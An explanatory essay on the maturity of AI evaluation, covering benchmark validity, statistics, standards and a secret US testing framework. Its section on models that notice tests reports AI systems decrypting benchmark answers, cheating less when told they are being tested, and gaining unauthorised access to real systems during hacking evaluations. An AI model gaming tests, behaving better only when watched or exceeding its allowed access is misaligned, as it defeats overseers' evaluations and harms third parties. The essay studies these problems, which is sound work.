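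The order also called for a voluntary framework. Developers could use it to ask whether a model is covered, and to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. On 4 August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources who said the White House did not plan to publish it. Only participating companies would get the details.

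Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes parts of the framework, citing people briefed on it. The framework applies to closed models (those not released for others to download and run) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition.

The government has good reasons to keep parts of such a test secret. A test of hacking ability may include real software flaws that attackers could exploit, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could keep its model just below it. Neither reason applies to a general description of what the government tests and who decides. In August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not.

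In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) makes a similar distinction. He accepts that the government should withhold information that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but sees no justification for hiding the criteria or the definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art". He argues that an outside evaluation is meant to give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims. If nobody can examine the evaluators' assumptions or competence, the evaluation cannot do this, and people may suspect that a company passed because of its political connections. He concludes that such a framework is worse than none. That seems too strong, since a secret test could still find a dangerous flaw before release, but it would give outsiders little reason for confidence.

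Secrecy may also affect competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the largest developers, since the White House had shown the framework to selected companies and largely excluded smaller and open-source ones. Open-source developers may lose less than this suggests, because the framework does not cover open models. A small company with a closed model has a bigger problem, because it cannot tell whether its next product will be covered, while its largest rivals helped to revise the rules. There is no public evidence so far that this has kept a company out of the market.

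Outside assessors can check a secret test without publishing it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money, act as outside assessors. NIST would publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. This would keep the test items classified and give someone outside the NSA a chance to catch mistakes.

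The government has released very little since August. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) announced that the non-profit was suing under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework and related records. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied for the four agencies involved. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the office had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all. It argued that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It also cited a cybersecurity law, the confidentiality of presidential advice and, for some records, commercial secrecy.

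The reply came with an index that lists the framework's title ("Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models"), date (31 July) and length (seven pages). A document that short can hardly contain many test items, which makes it harder to see why the government could not publish any of it. The national security exemption covers only properly classified material, so either Constantin's report was wrong or the framework's status later changed. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

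Government test results may also become harder to obtain. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

### When a vendor disputes a failed test

Suppose the benefits office publishes its method, keeps its 200 questions secret and sets a pass mark of 80 per cent. Birch gets 154 right (77 per cent), six short of passing, and its vendor disputes the result. The office may have run the software wrongly, marked correct answers as wrong or used faulty questions, or Birch may have scored below the pass mark by chance.

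To check the set-up, the vendor needs to know which version the office tested, what prompt and settings it used, and whether any replies failed or ran out of time. The office can disclose all of this without revealing any test questions. The vendor can then repeat the set-up on the practice questions, which should be enough to find out, for example, whether the office had cut off long replies.

Checking the marking is harder, because Birch's replies may reveal what the questions were. The office could show the vendor some of the 46 questions that Birch failed and then retire them, but a small sample can easily miss marking errors. If the office had wrongly marked six of the 46, a random sample of ten would include none of them about one time in five. Showing the vendor all 46 would let it check every failure, but the office would then have to replace almost a quarter of its test.

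An independent reviewer could read all the questions and replies under a confidentiality agreement and tell the vendor how many mistakes there were and what kind. Similarly, in disputes over American government contracts, a company's outside lawyers may read documents that the company itself may not. The reviewer should also check the questions that Birch got right, since a wrong answer key can raise a product's score as well as lower it. If the reviewer corrects any answers, the office must rescore every bidder.

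A product that would get 80 per cent of such questions right in the long run would, through bad luck, score 77 or less on about one test in six. The vendor therefore needs to see the margin of error, and the office could offer a second test on fresh questions. It should combine the two results instead of taking the better one, because extra attempts raise the chance of passing by luck. A product whose true score is 77 has about an 18 per cent chance of passing a single test, but a 44 per cent chance of passing at least one of three.

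If the office had also kept its method secret, as GSA's draft clause would have allowed, the vendor could not tell which of these complaints to make. The vendor might also object that the questions have little to do with the work of a benefits office. It can do so before anyone runs the test, because it needs only the criteria, the method and the practice questions.

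## What a mature science of evaluation would have to show

A vendor who objects that a test has little to do with the work of a benefits office is disputing its construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability or risk that its makers say it measures. Publishing the method lets the vendor raise the objection, but settling it takes evidence. The Chamber of Commerce called the science of evaluation too young without saying what evidence would make it old enough. Six questions would give the word "mature" a definite meaning:

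1. Does the test measure what its name promises?
2. Does one laboratory get the same result when it repeats the test?
3. Do different laboratories get the same result?
4. Do evaluators state correctly how uncertain the result is?
5. Does a better score predict better performance in use?
6. Can evaluators tell when a system behaves differently because it is under test?

A field can do well on some of these and badly on others. For example, every laboratory could agree on the average length of a chatbot's letters, and a caseworker would still not know whether the letters were correct.

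Weidinger and colleagues proposed a similar list. They expect a science to have theories that produce testable hypotheses, instruments that give consistent results, findings that hold outside the experiment, and a habit of refining its measurements. They add, from the history of cars, aircraft and medicines, that a field needs institutions that can fund and organise testing. The six questions also cover consistency and whether findings hold outside the experiment. They leave out refinement and institutions because these describe how a field improves rather than how good its results are today.

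Their criteria do not separately cover products that behave differently when tested, perhaps because medicines cannot do this and cars seldom do. Volkswagen's diesel cars were an exception, with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Such behaviour has become a pressing problem for AI models.

### Whether the test measures what its name promises

For *Measuring what Matters*, researchers searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Only 53.4 per cent of these papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended. About 78 per cent defined what they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness".

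More than a quarter of the benchmarks included questions that researchers chose partly because they were easy to obtain, which can distort scores. The AIME mathematics competition bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that students can work with by hand. A model that does well on AIME may still fail with larger numbers. The benefits office would have the same problem if it took its 200 questions from an old training quiz in which every family earned a round sum.

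The review examined what papers say about their benchmarks, and a benchmark may be sound even if its paper never argues that it is. The judgements were also somewhat subjective. When two experts read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks on the same subject ranked the models in a similar order. It measured the similarity with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

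Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, mostly agreed with each other. But reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well, so a buyer learns little from seeing separate scores for the two. Safety benchmarks often disagreed. For refusal of harmful requests, bias and detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative. An agency that picked the chatbot that scored safest on one of these benchmarks might have picked a different one using another benchmark with the same label.

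BBQ, a widely used test of bias, may mostly measure reasoning. One item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. This matters to buyers because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for a new commercial model.

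The way a benchmark scores answers also affected the rankings. Desai and colleagues found that a shared format, such as multiple choice or marking by an AI judge, had about twice as much influence as a shared subject. A safety score may therefore partly reflect how well a model's answers suit the AI judge.

Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. "Safety" covers many things, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. Some tests also worked as their designers intended. Benchmarks of over-refusal, which test whether a model refuses harmless requests, ranked models in nearly the opposite order from benchmarks of refusal, because cautious models tend to refuse harmful and harmless requests alike.

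Finding the cause of a validity problem usually requires each model's answer to each question. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators should routinely publish these records, and Desai and colleagues released theirs.

### Repeating a test in one laboratory and in several

An evaluator can check repeatability without outside help, by running the same test again. It needs only a good record of the first run, and experts broadly agree on what that record should contain. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues screened 748 papers, kept 52 that proposed ways to conduct or report evaluations, and extracted 730 recommendations, which they arranged into five stages from the design of a test to its publication. Practice lags far behind this advice. The median benchmark had 10.7 per cent of the documentation their format calls for, although software collected the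 documents and may have missed some.

Systems that carry out long tasks need to be tested more times, because an early mistake can change everything that follows. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 runs of 14 models, scored on twelve measures of reliability. It urges NIST to treat reliability as something that average accuracy does not capture.

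Agreement between laboratories is a harder test. Suppose three laboratories each run Alder three times on the benefits-office benchmark. The first gets scores of 80, 81 and 82, the second 85, 86 and 87, and the third 76, 77 and 78. Within each laboratory the standard deviation is one point, so each result looks precise. But the laboratories' averages are 81, 86 and 77, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. If one laboratory tested Alder and another tested Birch, a lead of two or three points would be almost no evidence that the higher-scoring model was better.

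Measurement institutes in other fields run this kind of comparison by sending the same sample to many laboratories. There is little similar evidence for AI, and it is mixed. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those from Stanford's HELM tests. On ten benchmarks the average correlation was 0.74, but on four that required exact wording it was only 0.25, probably because HELM had shown the models some solved examples first. Both figures are imprecise because the two projects had only three models in common, so swapping two adjacent models in one ranking would lower a correlation from 1 to 0.5.

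Epoch AI provides better news. It compared developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, with scores from its own runs:

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Mistral Large (July 2024) | 48.6 | 51.3 |

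None of these gaps exceeds one standard error, so chance could explain all of them. The ten-point gap Epoch found for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was therefore not typical. But GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test, which is about the easiest kind to reproduce. Larger disagreements were common in the wider collection that Reuel and colleagues studied.

Governments have begun to test AI systems together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an exercise that the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led with several other members. They tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. An agent can reach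 the right result in an unsafe way, so the testers wanted to examine its steps as well as its final answer. Their main aim was to improve methods, not to rank models. The exercise is good evidence that public laboratories can cooperate, but a buyer would also want to know how much the laboratories' scores differ when they test the same product.

### What a two-point lead is worth

Suppose Alder gets 82 per cent on 500 questions and Birch gets 80 per cent on a different 500, drawn at random from the same source. The standard error of the difference is

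√(0.82 × 0.18 / 500 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 500) = 0.0248,

or about 2.5 points. Alder's lead is therefore 0.8 standard errors. If the two products were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 42 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from Birch being 2.9 points better to Alder being 6.9 points better.

To detect a real two-point gap reliably, the office needs far more questions. By the usual convention, a test should have an 80 per cent chance of finding the gap, and only a 5 per cent chance of reporting one when none exists. The number of questions for each product is then

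*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.82 × 0.18 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.02² ≈ 6,000.

That makes 12,000 questions in total. The office can reduce this number by giving both products the same questions, because on separate tests one product might get more of the hard questions by chance. Questions that both products get right, or both get wrong, don't help determine which is better, so the noise comes from those that only one gets right. If these make up a share *d* of the test, the standard error of the difference is √((*d* − 0.02²)/*n*).

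| Questions that only one product gets right | Alder's lead on 500 shared questions, in standard errors | Shared questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30.8% (answers unrelated) | 0.8 | 6,000 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 3,900 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 1,950 |
| 6% | 1.8 | 1,170 |

In the third row, Alder alone is right on 6 per cent of the questions and Birch alone on 4 per cent. Giving both products the same questions cuts the number needed for each by about two-thirds. Even so, a benchmark of 200 questions could reliably detect only gaps of about six points or more. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a study which found that this kind of comparison can no longer rank the leading systems on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems.

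*Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 papers and found that only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Evaluators also have to decide which quantity their uncertainty estimate describes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report numbered AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in the test, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions.

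An extreme example shows why the difference matters. Suppose one model always gets the same 160 of 200 questions right and fails the other 40, while another has an 80 per cent chance of getting each question right. Both score about 80 per cent. A single run gives the first model's benchmark accuracy exactly, but its generalised accuracy has a standard error of 2.8 points, because another 200 questions might be easier or harder for it. Asking each question ten times would not reduce that error, but it would cut the second model's from 2.8 points to 0.9.

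The benefits office cares about generalised accuracy, since claimants will not ask the exact questions in the test. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, illustrates both measures with 22 leading models on three benchmarks. The researchers used generalised linear mixed models, a standard technique in other fields, to estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On GPQA Diamond, this gave narrower confidence intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averages did, but it required extra assumptions. Some pairs of models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A vendor could then truthfully claim that its model scored higher on the test, even though the office had little reason to expect better service from it.

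The technique can also reveal faults in a test. GPQA Diamond's question writers labelled the questions by difficulty, but their labels were only weakly related to how hard models found the questions. Either models and people struggle with different things or some of the labels are wrong.

Adding more questions does not correct an AI judge's bias. If the judge favours long answers and Alder is wordy, it may add three points to Alder's score however many questions it marks. With 6,000 questions, that false lead would look statistically convincing. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes running statistical tests on raw judge scores as the most dangerous common choice, and offers tests that correct for a judge's bias.

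### Borrowing from school examinations

Examiners face a similar problem when pupils sit different papers. Many use item response theory, which separates a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest form, the chance that a model of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *θ*)).

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73 per cent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27 per cent chance for one of difficulty 2. If the difficulty estimates are accurate, an evaluator can compare models that answered different questions. This would help a government that replaces its test questions every year.

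The estimated difficulties of the questions may be wrong. An examination board has thousands of pupils and perhaps 50 questions, while an AI benchmark often has thousands of questions and a few dozen models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the estimates. The researchers generated artificial answers using realistic abilities and difficulties from six benchmarks, then checked whether four estimation tools could recover those values. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the traditional tools sometimes failed on large benchmarks. The faster tools could give unreliable difficulties and rankings when there were few models, or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. *Model or Scaffold?* cites this work as evidence that 30 models are too few to estimate the properties of individual questions well.

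Other results look more encouraging. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated difficulties from only 12 models, then re-estimated them with each model left out in turn. The new estimates had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals. But each new set used 11 of the original 12 models, so the two would probably have agreed even if both were wrong. The simulations are a better check because the researchers knew the true values.

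With enough models, the method can work well. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* covers 192 models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. The researchers could predict a model's results from 1 to 3 per cent of the questions. That would make testing much cheaper, but a short test that predicts the score on a long one also reproduces the long test's flaws. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, applied a version of the theory to 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks and found "significant and varied shortcomings" in how well the benchmarks measured.

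### From the test to the job

Few benchmarks resemble real work. Fewer than one in ten of those reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* used complete real-world tasks. Weidinger and colleagues reported that, by December 2023, fewer than 6 per cent of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system. Newer tests may have improved on this, but the benefits office would still have to ask whether caseworkers notice the software's mistakes or copy them into their decisions.

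It could find out with a randomised trial in which some caseworkers get the software and others do not. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for such trials, and describes the evaluation of advanced AI as having "virtually no established standards" of good practice. Some difficulties are specific to AI. Caseworkers without the software may use a chatbot on their phones, which would make the software look less useful than it is. The vendor may also update its model halfway through, so nobody would know which version the result applies to. And results from experienced staff in one office may not apply to new staff in another.

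A trial shows whether one product helps. To find out whether a benchmark predicts performance in use, the government would need data on many products with different scores, and there may not be that many. With only five products, the correlation between scores and performance in use would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. A benchmark with a true correlation of 0.7 would help buyers but would usually miss that threshold. Agencies could collect more evidence by recording errors in the same way and pooling their records.

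### Models that notice the test

Some models now recognise when they are being evaluated and act on it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers. Decrypting the answers raises the score without any improvement in the skill being tested. In tests for bad behaviour, a model that recognises the test may behave better than it does in use.

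peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran a small experiment on this. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 received a programming task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When the instructions began with a line that called the task part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7 per cent. An evaluator who ran only the second version would have underestimated the problem nearly fivefold. For the previous model, Fable 5.1, the line made little difference (57 per cent against 53).

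The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They fit another observation in the same post, that Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of a set of artificial temptations but did cheat on an ordinary coding benchmark that happened to have a flaw.

Developers have started to measure models' awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses one such attempt, in the document Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal states, and an AI judge scored how far the model had treated each situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The judge gave a high score to 43 per cent of the transcripts, up from 32 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimated how much, or in which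 direction, this changed the model's behaviour. Readers therefore cannot correct the safety results for it. Even experts with full access can disagree about the effect. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute differ over whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they noticed the test.

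METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, has reviewed how Anthropic uses such evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument relied on a chain of claims, including that the models were unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities. Anthropic listed as a limitation that models might be aware of being tested more often than it believed.

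Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, not because Anthropic's training or safeguards had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, which is a serious criticism because a low-risk result is reassuring only if the test would have detected a higher one.

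Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it, but it appeared unredacted. Two weeks later METR published a review of a different section, on AI that automates research, for which it had seen extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Better access to the evidence had not settled whether they had.

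### The case that the field is more mature than its critics say

A government buying software can pick the best benchmarks and use them for narrow purposes. It does not have to rely on the average benchmark, by which critics tend to judge the field. *Measuring what Matters* applied its own checklist to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and found it a generally valid test of school arithmetic. The science was good enough for that purpose, but people claimed too much when they treated GSM8K as a test of logical reasoning.

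The field can draw on existing methods. Stanford AIMS Lab has written a textbook on the premise that evaluating AI is a measurement problem of the kind psychologists and examiners have worked on for a century. Many of the faults above have old, inexpensive remedies. An evaluator can record the settings, give rival products the same questions, calculate a margin of error and have people check a sample of the AI judge's marks.

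Rankings, which are often all a purchasing office needs, can also be more stable than the scores behind them. *Model or Scaffold?* cites research on agents in which changing the surrounding software changed the scores but not the rankings.

Instruments can also be useful long before anyone fully understands them. Early thermometers disagreed with each other, and Weidinger and colleagues point out that these disagreements led to better thermometers and eventually to a better understanding of temperature. A purchasing office that rejects an imperfect test still has to choose a vendor, and it may have to rely on written proposals drafted by an AI. A test that picks the better of two products 70 per cent of the time is worth having if the proposals would identify it only half the time.

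Much of this defence is convincing. Evaluators mostly know how to make results repeatable and state their uncertainty, but they fail to do it, so the problem there is closer to carelessness than to an immature science. The defence is weaker on construct validity for broad qualities such as safety, and on performance in use, where there is little evidence. It is weakest on models that recognise tests, because pupils who know they are sitting an examination do not usually become less able or more honest during it. Psychologists have long had methods for dealing with people who give flattering answers about themselves, but nobody yet knows how well those methods would work on a language model.

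### How the answer changes with the task

Face matching is close to ideal for testing. Two photographs either show the same person or they do not, and the evaluator can use reliable records to determine which. The test task is nearly the same as the task the software performs in use, and the software cannot behave better during a test unless someone programs it to.

Error rates can also be used to predict how often errors will happen in a particular use. Suppose a system wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. At a border gate that compares each traveller with one passport, that will hardly ever happen. If the police use the same system to search a database of a million strangers, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. Real photographs may be darker or older than those in the test, and errors may be more common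 for some groups of people, so an agency still has to measure the error rates on pictures like its own.

The benefits-office benchmark is nearly as strong. The law determines most answers, experts can check them, and the office has real cases to use. But the benchmark doesn't account for the caseworker, who may misread a correct answer.

General assistants are much harder to test. People disagree about what makes a good reply to a request like "Help me write to my landlord", so evaluators rely on voters or AI judges, whose own preferences affect the scores. A high average may also hide poor results on the few kinds of request that an agency cares about.

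With agents, it is unclear even what is being tested. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. *Model or Scaffold?* cites differences of up to 30 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified for the same model in different scaffolds. A vendor's score may therefore be a poor guide to how the model will perform in an agency's own scaffold. In the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the international network's members agree on eight points of good practice, such as setting clear objectives and reporting uncertainty, but list the testing of whole systems as an open question. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers only automated tests of models.

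Much of the evidence on agents' progress also comes from a single source. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) collected 71 quantitative findings about advanced AI, 52 of them from one METR programme that estimates the length of tasks that agents can complete half the time. These measurements are valuable, but they rely on the same set of tasks, so they are not 52 independent confirmations. Costa chose the sample for a particular analysis, so the share may be lower in the literature as a whole.

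When METR revised that test, the scale changed. Costa compared seven systems on both versions and found a slope of 1.206 on a logarithmic scale. If one system could handle tasks twice as long as another could on the old version, the ratio on the new version would typically be 2^1.206, or about 2.3. With only seven systems, the true slope could be anywhere from 1.02 to 1.39. Refining a test is a sign of a healthy science, but an agency that wrote the old numbers into a contract would need a way to convert them.

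Tests of dangerous capabilities and rare misbehaviour are the least mature. Nobody can use real attacks to check a test of whether a model would help terrorists, and successful prevention often leaves nothing to observe. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent runs, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its rate of misbehaviour is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 incidents in a million uses. This assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as it did in the test.

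Evaluators can also be wrong about the conditions of their own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking evaluations built by an outside partner. The instructions stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It found the fourth only after discovering more transcripts while preparing material for METR.

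## What it means to standardise, and whether it is too early

Whether it is too early for a standard depends on what the standard covers. One standard could require someone to check the internet connection before a hacking test. That rule might have kept Claude out of other organisations' systems, and writing it would not have required a better science of evaluation. Another standard could set how well a model may do at hacking before its developer has to hold it back. That rule is much harder to write, because it requires knowing what the test measures and how often a high score leads to real attacks.

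### Six levels of standard

The least demanding kind of standard defines terms. Writing one requires knowing which distinctions matter, but not which test is best. AI evaluators have yet to agree even on basic terms. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for independent evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an "evaluation" as a set of tasks given to a model, and notes in a footnote that others call this a "benchmark". The network uses "capability elicitation" for adjusting prompts and settings until a model shows what it can do, while NIST calls this "performance optimisation". A poor definition usually does little harm, because people can translate, but it can cause trouble in a contract. If the benefits office asks for "red teaming", one vendor may quote a price for two weeks of expert work and another for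 an afternoon with an automated list of prompts.

A reporting standard lists what evaluators must disclose, such as the prompt and the number of attempts. Writing one requires knowing which details can change a score, and there is already good evidence on that. If the standard omits a detail, the next version can add it, and the old reports remain usable. A standard that requires too much wastes evaluators' time or leads them to publish less.

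A procedural standard also requires evaluators to follow the same steps, so there needs to be evidence that each step improves the results, and on which kinds of test. For example, the network suggests that evaluators start by using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions to adjust their prompts and the other 20 to 30 per cent to calculate the reported score. With 200 questions, the benefits office would base its reported score on only 40 to 60, and the margin of error for a score of 85 per cent would be 9 to 11 points either way instead of five. The network notes that these percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more, so an office following the guide can ignore the percentages. Under a compulsory standard with the same percentages, it would have to accept the wider margin or write several hundred more questions.

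Statistical practice covers how evaluators calculate uncertainty and compare scores. Most of the methods are old, but they have to suit the test. Suppose a standard requires evaluators to treat each question as independent, and the benefits office's 200 questions come from 40 families' files, with five questions on each. Software that misreads a file will tend to get several questions about that family wrong. If the correlation between answers about the same family is 0.5, the variance of the score is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large as it would be if the answers were independent, and the true margin of error is nearly nine points instead of five. This mistake is hard to notice because every report that follows the standard looks rigorous.

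In 2024 the Chamber of Commerce objected to standardising a particular test. To choose one well, a government has to know that the test measures what it should, that different laboratories get similar results and that developers cannot easily game it. NIST still lists how to establish the first of these, construct validity, among its open questions. Developers design their products for the official test, so a test that rewards the wrong thing misdirects all of them.

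A passing score is the most demanding thing to standardise. Suppose caseworkers face 10,000 difficult questions a year and, without software, get 75 per cent of them right. If a product that scored 85 per cent on the test did equally well in use, and caseworkers followed its advice, their mistakes would fall from 2,500 to 1,500. A passing score of 90 would exclude that product, while a passing score of 70 would allow one that did worse than the staff. Evaluators can estimate these numbers, but someone else has to decide how many mistakes a government should accept and who should suffer from them.

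Some of these levels depend on others. A pass mark means little without an agreed test, because a vendor can look for an easier test. But a government can require full reporting without choosing a test, and it can settle vocabulary without doing either.

### The argument from immaturity

A full version of the argument against adopting a standard test now would go like this:

1. Evaluation methods are unsettled, so the best test available today will probably look poor in a few years.
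2. A standard fixes one method for everyone.
3. Once people have organised their work around a method, they find it hard to leave.
4. Waiting for a better method costs less than being stuck with a poor one.

There is good evidence that methods are unsettled for particular tests. SWE-bench Verified, for example, came out in August 2024, and OpenAI abandoned it after 18 months. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) usually takes about three years to get from a proposal to a published standard, so a committee that had started work on the test when it came out would probably still be drafting.

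NIST, which has no AI product to sell, agrees with the vendors on this point. In its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for an international standard, NIST wrote that the field "is developing too rapidly" for a specific or technical document, but it still proposed common definitions and a general framework for choosing tests.

A standard can fix how a test is run and revised without fixing its content. Examination boards write new papers every year under the same rules, and the IIHS changes the crash-test results that a car needs for its award. A government could likewise adopt a standard for AI evaluations that says who chooses the questions, how often they change and how vendors can object.

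### Whether people can leave a poor standard

The best-known example of lock-in comes from the economist Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typewriter makers settled on the QWERTY keyboard in the 1870s, after a design process meant partly to stop the type bars from jamming. Typists learned QWERTY because offices used it, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout. In the 1930s August Dvorak patented a layout that he said was faster. US Navy experiments in the 1940s suggested that switching to it would recover the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. Hardly anyone switched, and David concluded that early accidents had committed the industry to the wrong system.

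Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was no good evidence that Dvorak's layout was much better. The Navy had measured its two groups of typists in different ways, and Dvorak was probably involved in the study. In 1956 Earle Strong ran a more careful experiment for the General Services Administration. Ten typists who switched to Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. With further training they improved more slowly than ten others who practised on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that if retraining had paid for itself in ten days, employers could have made money by doing it.

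Their reply makes the keyboard a poor example of lock-in, but it does not show that lock-in never happens. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, 1985) explains how people can stay with an old standard when they would all prefer a new one. Suppose the benefits office and the tax office both use an old test, which is worth 10 a year to each, partly because they can share results. A new test would be worth 14 to each if both adopted it. An office that used either test alone would get only 6.

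If the offices know each other's preferences, the switch is easy, because whichever moves first can count on the other to follow. Now suppose the benefits office thinks that the tax office will follow with probability *p*. Moving first is worth

14*p* + 6(1 − *p*),

which exceeds 10 only if *p* is more than one half. If both offices doubt each other, they may wait indefinitely. Farrell and Saloner found that talking solves the problem when both want to change, but can make change less likely when they disagree. In a later paper, they showed that the opposite mistake is possible too. New users may rush to a new standard and strand everyone who still depends on the old one.

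Switching AI benchmarks is easier than switching keyboard layouts, because developers can run a model on a new test within hours, while typists had to relearn a skill. Most of the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found in developers' 2025 announcements appeared in only one company's announcements, so developers are hardly stuck with a few old tests. If anything, they change voluntary tests too often for buyers to compare products.

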